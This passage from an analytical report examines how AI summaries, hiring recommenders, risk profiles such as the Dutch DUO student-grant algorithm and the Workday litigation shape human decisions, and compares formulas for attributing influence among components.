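Newer models have long since overtaken Gemma and Llama 3, so the results are a poor guide to the software a council would buy today. The more useful finding is that two similar models behaved so differently on the same narrow task. A council could not tell from a supplier's description of that task which kind of model it was getting. It could find out by repeating Rickman's test on its own records, and run the test again after each software update.

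### How much a summary's framing changes a reader's choice

Shopping experiments give some idea of how wording can affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes one in which 70 people read either original product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. That gap is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy, not "32% more likely" as the university puts it.

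The researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the framing drastically, for instance from negative to positive. Smaller changes are more common. The published study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports that models changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), explains the scoring. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a case as changed if the labels differed. In that version, product reviews went from negative to positive in about 2% of cases or fewer.

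If such reversals happened in 2% of summaries and no other change affected readers, the average effect on purchases would be about 0.6 percentage points. As with the hypothetical document sorter, the average effect would be small even though a few cases would be strongly affected.

A summary's effect depends on when people read it as well as how it is worded. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to buy each of four products for a friend. Participants answered after reading the product description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers had edited the summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each.

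According to the regression, a summary moved people's answers towards it by about 0.8 points if they saw it before the reviews and 0.4 points if they saw it afterwards. A negative summary shown first had by far the largest effect, about 1.35 points. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, so people who read the summary first could still change their minds after reading the reviews.

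Care managers use summaries because they don't have time to read the record, so they are unlikely to correct a misleading summary in the same way, by reading the record afterwards. If a council wants managers to check summaries against the record, it could have them read the most recent assessment in full before they open the summary, although this would use up some of the time saved.

Participants also often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even though the summary had changed their answer more. They made the opposite mistake only about 5% of the time. So a council that asked its staff whether summaries affected their decisions would probably underestimate the effect.

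These were shoppers making imaginary purchases, and the edited summaries differed much more than Gemma's descriptions of men and women did. Care managers are trained and have to answer for their decisions. An experiment closer to Rickman's question would give care managers the male and female versions of Gemma's summaries and compare how many hours of care they propose.

### Choosing between candidates with a biased assistant

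Summaries of job applications can vary in a similar way. *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, by Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, used controlled changes to invented résumés to test whether language models treated demographic groups differently, and found meaningful differences in the summaries. It also tested how models rank applicants, which gives the recruiter a more direct recommendation than a summary does.

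*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how people respond to biased AI recommendations. In the study, 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated language model. They chose candidates for 16 jobs, including systems analyst, nurse practitioner and housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how strongly the recommendations favoured some races over others.

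Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased toward either group, participants followed its preference. When the bias was severe, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to Human Resources Director's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

If that figure holds for bias in both directions, the reliance measure used for the Allegheny screeners gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 1, or 80%. This is very high, but the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no strong reason to reject the advice. Real recruiters also choose between clearly stronger and weaker applicants, and might follow a bad recommendation less often in those cases. Suppose 30 of a recruiter's 100 choices are between near-equals, and the software changes 40% of those and none of the others. It then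 changes 12 choices in 100, which would still matter a great deal if all 12 went against the same group.

The TechRepublic headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* calls the participants recruiters, but the university describes them only as people. Experienced recruiters might follow biased recommendations less often, though the mammography experiments suggest that experience reduces the problem without eliminating it.

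Wilson and colleagues also looked at whether AI literacy, people's own biases and measures against discrimination made a difference. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director-led study inspiring HR process changes* (2025), *Inc.* magazine drew on the study to advise employers to test hiring staff for subconscious bias before they choose candidates. The test may make staff more alert to race in the recommendations, but it seems unlikely to be enough, because participants as a group showed no racial preference until the software introduced one.

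Distrusting the software does not reliably protect people from its bias either. Wilson and colleagues found that, in some circumstances, biased recommendations influenced people even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop are therefore not enough.

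### The 900 applicants the recruiter never sees

A recruiter who judges applicants independently cannot correct the mistakes of the tool that filtered them, but her employer can measure those mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs. A tool passes 100 of them to a recruiter, who never sees its scores and picks five people independently. She could choose just as independently whether the tool was excellent or useless.

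| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants passed to the recruiter | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, worth interviewing in her view | 20 | 20 |
| Applicants rejected by the tool | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, worth interviewing if she had seen them | 9 | 180 |
| Share of all suitable applicants rejected | 31% | 90% |

Tool B is no better than a lottery, because 20% of the applicants are suitable in both the group it passes and the group it rejects. But the recruiter's records look the same with either tool. She reads 100 applications, finds 20 good ones and hires five people. Evidence about how freely she chose would not reveal the other 180 suitable applicants, whom Tool B rejected.

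To tell the tools apart, someone has to look at the rejected applications. The employer could draw 100 of the 900 at random, mix them with the 100 that the tool passed, remove anything that shows which are which, and ask the recruiter to mark everyone worth interviewing. Among the 100 rejected applicants, she would find about one suitable person with Tool A and about 20 with Tool B.

Showing that a tool rejects almost no suitable applicants takes more work than detecting a bad tool. If the recruiter finds no suitable applicants in a sample of 100, the employer can be 95% confident that there are at most about 25 among the 900. If she finds none in a sample of 300, the limit falls to about seven.

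A sample that is large enough overall can also be too small for the group most at risk. If 60 of the 900 rejected applicants are over 55, a random sample of 100 will include only about seven of them. The employer could review all 60, or combine results from many vacancies if it uses the tool the same way for each.

If the recruiter reviews 100 extra files, this check doubles her reading and removes some of the filter's benefit. An employer could do it for one vacancy in ten and after each software update, and could also interview any good candidates it turned up. The check compares the tool with the recruiter's own judgement, so it estimates the tool's influence but doesn't show who would have done the job best.

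Employers may not realise that software that ranks applicants can also filter them out. *Human Resources Director* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. But if a recruiter reads a ranked list of 1,000 applicants from the top and stops after 100 because she has enough good candidates, nobody reviews the other 900. The supplier can truthfully say that its software rejected nobody, even though the effect on those 900 is the same as if it had rejected them.

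### Recruitment tools in the draft EU guidelines

The European Commission would treat both the filter and the ranked list as high-risk, whatever the recruiter does with them. Under its draft guidelines, a tool evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision-making process, for example by producing a shortlist, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. In another of the draft's examples, a background-check tool rates applicants as low, medium or high risk. The Commission warns that employers may exclude the "high risk" applicants before anyone reviews their files, even though human review is formally part of the process.

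The examples of recruitment tools show where the draft puts the boundary.

| What the tool does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Scores and ranks CVs against a job description | High-risk |
| Searches CVs and online profiles for a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Decides which qualifications the job needs | High-risk |
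| Checks a professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Looks for bias in anonymised past hiring decisions | Exempt |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not a listed use |

Some of these are easy to defend. The accreditation checker returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem by hand, so someone is likely to notice a mistake. The distinction between the two kinds of job-description tool is also sensible, because a tool that decides which qualifications are necessary can exclude people before they apply.

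The exemption for the searchable database is harder to justify. Suppose 200 applicants speak Polish and the software fails to record this for ten of them. A recruiter who searches for Polish speakers will miss those ten. The database has no material impact on selection, as the Commission says, only if the software reads CVs accurately or recruiters also look at the ones their searches miss. The draft's reason for the exemption also seems unclear, since it calls the task narrow and procedural but cites the provision on preparatory tasks.

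The difference between this database and the high-risk search tool is small in practice. In both cases, a recruiter enters criteria and gets a list of matching people. A supplier could remove the word "shortlist" from its product and claim the exemption while recruiters kept using the results as a shortlist.

The recruitment examples do not include a program that summarises CVs. Under the draft, software that displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk use, while software that produces "competence profiles" that affect shortlisting falls within it. A three-sentence summary lies somewhere between these. It has no score, but it leaves out some of the CV, and Rickman's results show that what a model leaves out can vary with a person's gender.

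### Whether a software supplier takes part in hiring

An American court is considering a similar question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening features, and that all of them rejected him. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports that he alleges the software blocked him before employers had considered him.

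Job applicants suing Workday argue that its tools discriminate by age, race, sex and disability, and that Workday is liable. Workday's position resembles Schufa's. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

So far the court has allowed the plaintiffs to sue Workday as an agent acting on the employers' behalf. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that this covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria that an employer chose. If an employer requires a nursing licence and the software rejects everyone without one, the employer is responsible for that rule.

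It is less clear what happens when the software and the employer both contribute to the outcome. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports a strong, good, fair or low match. Suppose an employer reads only the strong and good matches, and the software rates an applicant low. Nobody reads her application, but someone would have if the software had rated her strong or good, or if the employer had chosen to read low matches too.

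In May 2025, the court in Mobley's case against Workday provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group and to refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action. Strydom reports that the court will hear that request on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

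To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday says there is no evidence of this. Such evidence would establish only that the software had processed the person's applications. An employer might have ignored the score or used it to reject everyone below a cut-off.

Workday also argues that the case involves three features from two developers, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. This is a good reason to doubt that millions of applicants had the same experience. But the same argument makes it hard for Workday to show that its tools had little influence in general.

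The most useful evidence would be a record, for each employer, of how the software rated every applicant and which applications a person then opened. If recruiters at one company had opened every application rated "strong" and none rated "low", that would be good evidence that the ratings determined which applications people read, though it would not show how many of the unread applicants the company would have hired. Workday may not be able to supply such a record. According to Strydom, the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and Workday is not free to access it. The applicants may therefore have to ask each employer separately.

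## Fraud checks on Dutch student grants: measuring each stage

A Dutch fraud check left the kind of record that would help most in the Workday case, showing how software rated everyone and whom staff then picked. The Netherlands pays students a larger grant if they live away from their parents. The difference is about €2,000 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Some students claim the larger grant while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose homes to visit. It kept the scores, selections and outcomes, so auditors could later measure each stage separately.

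### From a score to a home visit

DUO commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Its report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), describes a short set of fixed rules that gave every recipient a score from 0 to 180. Each recipient was assigned one number for the type of education, a second for age and distance from the parents' address, and a third for how long the student had lived away and any mismatch in recorded ages. The score was the first number multiplied by the sum of the other two. The first number was 1.2 for the most basic vocational courses and 0.8 for university, so a student on one of those vocational courses scored 50% higher than an otherwise identical university student.

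The scores sorted students into five risk categories, with a sixth for those whose distance from their parents was unknown. A DUO employee then worked through a regional list, generally from the highest score down, and chose whom to visit. The list also showed names, addresses and dates of birth. Written instructions told staff to skip some students, such as couples and residents of student houses, and to select others, such as those in the top three categories who had registered near their parents' home. Contractors made the visits. DUO then decided whether the student had misused the grant, and the student could object.

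None of this involved machine learning, so a law that covers only AI might not apply to it. The profile's task was also narrow, since it ranked names for a person to review. Yet *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored more than 350,000 students and contributed to discrimination that went unnoticed for over ten years. The criteria had been public since 2012. DUO reviewed the profile after a national scandal over childcare benefits, but it seems to have looked only for direct discrimination. It found none because the profile did not use anyone's origin.

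### Two audits and a missing variable

In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The education ministry stopped the risk-based checks and commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate. DUO held no data on students' origins, so PwC's *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs* relied on migration statistics by postcode. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that PwC found indirect discrimination and thought DUO's staff had contributed to it by carrying out more checks in areas with relatively many immigrants.

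Postcodes are an imprecise guide to students' origins, because the students in a neighbourhood may differ from its other residents. In May 2024 the national statistics office provided data on the students' actual origins at each stage, as totals for groups rather than for individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses these totals. The results were worse than PwC's, as the minister acknowledged in a letter quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

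Many auditors never get such data. Holstege and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need it, in which a clustering program repeatedly splits students into groups that the profile treated differently. When Algorithm Audit tried this on the 2014 data, the profile had rated 3% of one cluster as high-risk and 53% of another. The second cluster consisted entirely of vocational students, many of whom lived near their parents. An auditor can use these results to decide which students to ask about. In this case, though, the clusters mostly reflect the profile's own weights, and someone still needs other data to find out that many of these students come from migrant families.

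### Multiplying the ratios

If each stage of a pipeline simply passes some people on, a group's chance of reaching the end is the product of its chances at each stage. The ratio between two groups' chances multiplies in the same way:

final ratio = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃

The table applies this to 2014. "Non-European background" means the student or a parent was born outside Europe. The ratio compares these students' chance of reaching each stage with that of students of Dutch origin.

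| Stage in 2014 | Students | Non-European background | Ratio so far | Growth at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | 1.0 | |
| Rated high-risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Selected by staff, with a known outcome | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 | × 3.1 |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% | at least 20.5 | at least × 3.3 |

The 6.2 uses all recipients as its baseline, so it already includes the profile's 2.0. Manual selection multiplied the ratio by 6.2 / 2.0, or 3.1. Algorithm Audit gives no ratio for the last row, but students of Dutch origin can make up at most 13.7% of that group, so the ratio is at least 20.5.

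The disparity stopped growing at the objection stage. Students of non-European background filed 85.2% of the objections in 2014, and DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin. These equal rates offer limited reassurance, because if DUO had wrongly accused these students more often than others, a good objection procedure should have upheld a larger share of their objections.

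Multiplication also assumes that nobody skips a stage, and here some people did. Roughly a quarter of the about 3,180 students selected by staff (including those whose check had no outcome) were not in the high-risk group. Within the high-risk group, staff selected students of non-European background 5.5 times as often as students of Dutch origin, but within the low-risk group only 1.8 times as often. The 3.1 is therefore not the ratio at which staff picked from any actual list.

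Another calculation avoids this problem. If staff had selected the same share of students from every origin within each of the high, low and unknown groups, students of non-European background would have been about 1.7 times as likely as everyone else to be on the final list, purely because of how the profile had sorted them. They were actually 6.1 times as likely, so manual selection multiplied the disparity by about 3.7. Both calculations therefore suggest that manual selection added more to the disparity than the profile did.

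In 2019, by contrast, when most recipients were vocational students, the profile rated students of non-European background as high-risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin (0.9 times as often). This was partly because DUO did not know where many migrants' parents lived and put those migrants in the unknown category. After staff made their manual selection, the ratio was 3.6, four times as high. The profile still rated a disproportionate share of the children of non-European migrants as high-risk, but the ratio for the whole group did not show this. An inspector who tested only the profile that year could have concluded that it was harmless.

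### Why the stages are not separate causes

These figures show where the disparity grew, but not how much the profile and the staff each contributed. Staff saw the scores and started at the top of the list, so some of the growth during manual selection may come from following the profile closely. Students of non-European background made up 43.5% of the "very high" category and 31.2% of the "high" one. An employee who picked at random from the "very high" category alone would, on average, have selected 43.5% students of non-European background using only the score. The actual share among the high-risk students staff selected was 73.9%, so following the scores explains some of the growth but probably not most of it.

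In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but they were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to be selected for a visit. Algorithm Audit thinks this gap probably arose because the instructions told staff to look for students near their parents, although the score had already counted distance. It recommends not using the same criterion at two stages.

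This makes it hard to say what would have happened without the profile. Staff with the same instructions might have found many of the same students or, given a quarter of a million names in no particular order, might have chosen a very different group. DUO already divided the students into regional lists, so it could have found out with a withholding test, in which staff in randomly chosen regions received a shuffled list without scores. Formulas for dividing credit between stages also need an estimate of what staff would have done without the score, and the audit's totals do not provide one.

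### Finding fraud only where DUO looked

DUO's process was good at finding misuse. In 2014, 38.9% of the students it selected had misused the grant, compared with 3.6% of a random sample. But its records are a poor guide to which students misuse the grant most.

Suppose an agency deals with two groups of 10,000 students each, and 4% of each group misuse the grant. It checks 500 students at random from the first group and 100 from the second, and finds 20 cases in the first and 4 in the second. The first group now makes up 83% of known offenders. If the agency divides next year's 600 checks in proportion to the cases found, it will again check 500 and 100. The imbalance never corrects itself, and each year's results seem to confirm it, even though both groups misuse the grant at the same rate.

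DUO may have started from such a sample. It set the profile's weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, and nobody recorded how it had chosen those students. It also stopped visiting student houses after 2013, partly because checks on 366 residents in Groningen had found little misuse. This was sensible, but it meant that later checks would not show whether misuse in student houses had changed.

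In the invented example, the agency could spot the problem by dividing cases by checks, which gives 4% for both groups. This works only if the agency chooses whom to check at random within each group, which DUO did not do. Among visits in 2014 with a known outcome, DUO found misuse in about 60% of visits to students of non-European background and 17% of visits to other students. Perhaps staff had stronger grounds for suspecting the students they picked from the first group, or students in that group did misuse the grant more often. The visits themselves may also have been unfair. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's briefing *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer (NSC) over de discriminerende vooringenomenheid* says that the distortion seemed to extend to the visits, but Algorithm Audit could not investigate this.

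Random checks could settle part of the question, but DUO's samples were too small. The 2014 sample contained only 14 cases of misuse, 7 among the 49 students the profile rated high-risk and 7 among the other 338, which suggests that the profile had some value. The 2017 sample, which covered only vocational students, contained 2 cases among 111 high-risk students and 9 among the other 182, so the profile seems to have been useless or worse for that group.

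DUO would need to check about 750 randomly chosen students from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a misuse rate of 3% from one of 6%. It made 2,810 visits in 2014, so it had the capacity to do this. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* explains that DUO switched to random checks alone in June 2023, which should gradually produce the missing evidence.

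### Selective adherence

Staff could also have increased the disparity by trusting the score more when it pointed at some students than at others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, members of the public received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. This comparison tests whether people defer more to algorithms than to experts, but measuring how much the prediction changed their decisions would require a test in which it was withheld.

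The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently exposed an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, had made officials more alert to the danger. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that civil servants differ from the public for other reasons.

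DUO's figures for 2014 look much like selective adherence.

| Share of students whom staff selected in 2014 | Low-risk | High-risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-European background | 0.61% | 11.5% | about 19-fold |
| Everyone else | 0.33% | 2.3% | about 7-fold |

A high risk score went with a much larger rise in selection for students of non-European background. But staff were instructed to pick out students living near their parents only in the top three risk categories. Students of non-European background more often lived near their parents, so this instruction could produce a similar pattern without stereotyping. In 2019 the disparity was slightly larger among low-risk students (4.2 times) than among high-risk students (3.6 times), which does not fit selective adherence, although staff selected only 60 low-risk students that year. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials'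 prejudice caused the disparity, but it did not investigate how the disparity in manual selection arose.

People can also follow advice selectively for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock prediction system, found that the officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. A DUO employee who already found an address suspicious might likewise have taken a high score as confirmation. To distinguish this from an effect of ethnicity, DUO could give staff old lists with only the names changed, much as Rickman changed only the gender in care records. A change in the selections would show that the names mattered.

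### Repayment and compensation

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful because its criteria had no objective justification, Computable reports. That month, the cabinet also decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. Holstege and colleagues put the compensation plan announced in 2024 at €61 million. DUO began making repayments in September 2025.

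In April 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) accepted that the state was also liable for damages. It plans to offer €500 to each of about 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to each of about 10,000 who had both. Those with a penalty can ask for an individual assessment instead, though they may receive less. The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030.

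The offers are open to students of any origin, and the government is not trying to work out which of them DUO would have left alone without the profile. The ministry accepts that some of the money will go to people who really were living with their parents, because DUO obtained its evidence against them unlawfully too.

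## Formulas for dividing influence among components

The Dutch state was liable for both the risk profile and the staff, so it did not have to decide how much of the discrimination came from each. That question is harder to avoid when different companies supply the components, or when a law regulates only components with enough influence. Researchers have proposed several formulas for dividing influence, which can produce different results for the same decision.

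Suppose a benefits office uses three AI tools. Tool A compares addresses, tool B checks declared income and tool C looks for altered documents. Each can flag a claim, and the office refuses any claim with at least two flags. All three tools flag one woman's claim, so the office refuses it.

### The but-for test and the degree of responsibility

Under the *but-for test*, something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If tool A had not raised its flag, two flags would remain and the office would still refuse. The same is true of B and C, so the test gives each tool zero influence, even though the flags were the office's only reason to refuse.

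Lawyers have a partial remedy in the NESS test, which Halpern (2014) compares with his own approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. A condition passes if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. A's and B's flags are enough for a refusal together but not separately, so A passes, and B and C pass for the same reason. The test gives a yes or no for each tool but doesn't measure how much it mattered.

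Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that someone would have to change, while the outcome stays the same, before the outcome depends on the component. The component's *degree of responsibility* is then

1 / (1 + *k*)

A component's degree of responsibility is zero if no set of changes makes the outcome depend on it. For tool A, removing B's flag leaves A's and C's, so the office still refuses. Removing A's flag as well leaves only C's, so the office grants the claim. A's flag became decisive after one other change, so *k* = 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. B and C get 1/2 for the same reason. If only A and B had raised flags, removing either would have led to a grant, so *k* would be 0 and each would have a degree of 1.

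These degrees add up to 1.5 or 2, so they are not shares of a whole. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winning voters has a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern add that low degrees can indicate fault tolerance, since no single component is critical. An engineer may want that, but it also means the claimant cannot get her claim granted by correcting one false flag.

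Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone believed before acting. If tool A's supplier thinks the office is equally likely to refuse claims on A's flag alone (a degree of responsibility of 1) or to use the three-tool rule with all three flags going up (1/2), the supplier's degree of blame is 3/4. A lawyer could argue that the supplier should have found out which rule the office used, and they allow the calculation to use what someone ought to have known. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) similarly compares an action with an alternative and takes into account what each party knew.

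### A test on recommender systems

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, calculated degrees of responsibility for 258,809 cases in which a recommender system did or did not put a particular item in a user's top ten. In the pipelines they built, nine programs each nominated items, and later steps merged and ranked the nominations.

For one user, the film *Mary Poppins* missed the top ten. Switching off one of the nine programs made no difference, nor did switching off three others together. Switching off all four moved the film up to sixth place. The first program's *k* was 3, and its degree of responsibility was 1/4. It had supported competing films, which took the limited places, and had never nominated *Mary Poppins*. A hiring tool could contribute to someone's rejection in the same way, by promoting other applicants.

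Switching off one component at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the cases in which a component had some responsibility, depending on the data and the pipeline. But 90% to 98% of the items that missed the top ten would still have missed it whatever combination of components was switched off.

Li and colleagues could do this because software can run the same case again. Nine components that are either on or off have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and twenty would have more than a million. Li and colleagues also reran every later step after each change, because a ranking program's output depends on its input. An office can't repeat a case this way with a caseworker, because she will remember the file the second time she reads it.

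### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a result into shares. If the three tools' flags go up one at a time, the flag that brings the total to two gets the credit for the refusal.

| Order in which the flags go up | Flag that causes the refusal |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each flag causes the refusal in two of the six orders, so each tool's share is 1/3. The general formula for component *i* is

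share of *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of components, *S* is a set of flags that are already up, and *v* is 1 if those flags lead to a refusal and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every *S* that leaves out *i*. For tool A, the second bracket is 1 only when *S* is B alone or C alone. Each has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so the total is again 1/3.

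The Shapley value divides a result among components so that the shares always add up to the whole, and a component that never makes a difference gets nothing. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) notes that it is the only measure that satisfies a certain list of such properties.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure how much an input affects a program's decisions by replacing it with a random value and seeing how the result changes. In their example, a moving company's software approves 20% of female applicants. Randomising their recorded gender does not change the number approved, but randomising their weight-lifting ability raises it. The software therefore relies on weight-lifting ability rather than gender, even though the two are correlated. Because several inputs may matter together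 when none matters alone, Datta and colleagues also randomise sets of inputs and can use the Shapley value to divide the joint effect among the inputs.

Their method gives a slightly different answer for the three tools. Suppose each tool independently flags 10% of claims. Replacing one of the claimant's flags with a random draw doesn't change the decision, because the other two remain. Replacing two leads to a grant 81% of the time, and replacing all three leads to one 97.2% of the time. Each tool's share is a third of 97.2%, or 32.4%. If each tool flagged half of all claims, the share would fall to 16.7%, even with the same claim and the same office rule, because the random draws would restore the flags more often.

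The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility can also give different answers about which component matters. Li and colleagues looked at items that missed the top ten where at least one component had some responsibility. The component with the highest Shapley score had any responsibility in only 25% to 61% of these cases. One reason is that the Shapley value also counts changes that start from combinations in which the item would already have made the top ten.

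### Splitting a system into modules

A supplier can use redundancy to make a decisive system look harmless. If a program's flag alone leads to a refusal, the program is decisive under the but-for test. The supplier can replace it with three modules and a rule that any two flags lead to a refusal. Whenever all three modules agree, each has zero influence under the test.

This works only if the modules overlap. If a refusal required all three flags, removing any one would change the outcome. Overlap also determines whether a withholding test would detect the problem.

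| Share of all claims | Three independent tools | Three copies of one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by each tool | 10% | 3% |
| Refused with all three tools | 2.8% | 3% |
| Refused without tool A | 1.0% | 3% |
| Refused without any of them | 0% | 0% |

If the tools are independent, withholding A's flags prevents nearly two-thirds of refusals, even though A makes no difference to the claimant with three flags. If they are three copies of the same tool, withholding A's flags never changes the decision. The supplier could then run a large, honest experiment on each module and report no effect every time, even though the modules together decided every refusal.

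The obvious remedy is to remove all three at once, and the draft EU guidelines similarly treat connected AI systems as one. But this requires knowing which modules belong together. Ten modules can form 1,023 groups, and if several companies supply them, they may all be unwilling to switch off their own modules to test the others.

The Shapley value gives some protection because the shares of the supplier's three modules still add up to 1, but this protection weakens when other companies' tools take part in the decision. Suppose the office adds up points and refuses any claim that reaches three. Supplier X's tool adds two points, tools from suppliers Y and Z add one each, and all three fire. X's tool brings the total to three or more in four of the six orders in which the tools can be added, so X's share is 2/3. Now X splits its tool into two modules that add one point each and always fire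 together. The office refuses the same claims as before, but each of the four equal modules now has a share of 1/4, so X's total falls to 1/2.

This is a known problem in weighted voting, where parties hold different numbers of votes. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) examines how a player can gain or lose power by splitting into several identities. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that large players who split cannot raise their combined Shapley power above twice their share of the votes. But a supplier seeking an exemption wants its measured power to fall, and the paper offers only a conjecture that splitting cannot reduce power by too much.

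### Effects that pass through a person

The three tools affect the outcome through a fixed rule, but many components affect it only through what a caseworker reads. Suppose another tool summarizes each file. It cannot refuse or reorder claims, so it can affect a decision only by changing what the caseworker thinks.

Statisticians call a step between the tool and the decision, such as the caseworker's opinion, a *mediator*. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let *Y* be the decision and *Z* the caseworker's opinion. The comparison is between the tool being on (*x*) and off (*x*\*).

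direct effect = E[*Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x*\*))] − E[*Y*(*x*\*)]

indirect effect = E[*Y*(*x*\*, *Z*(*x*))] − E[*Y*(*x*\*)]

E is the average over cases. The direct effect is the change in decisions when the tool is turned on but the caseworker's opinion stays as it would have been without it. The indirect effect is the change in decisions when her opinion shifts as the tool would shift it, but everything else stays as if the tool were off.

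The summariser's direct effect is zero. Its supplier could truthfully tell a regulator that the tool has no direct effect on decisions even if misleading summaries caused hundreds of people to lose their benefits, because all of that harm would be indirect.

A *path-specific effect* extends the idea to components that act through several routes. Suppose the tool also sends letters asking claimants for missing papers, and claims lapse if nobody replies. The office grants 700 of 1,000 claims with the tool off, 670 with only the letters and 650 with only the summaries. The letters alone reduce grants by 30 and the summaries alone by 50. If the office grants 620 with both, the total reduction is 80, which is the sum of the two effects. If it grants 635, the total reduction is only 65, because 15 claims would have failed by either route.

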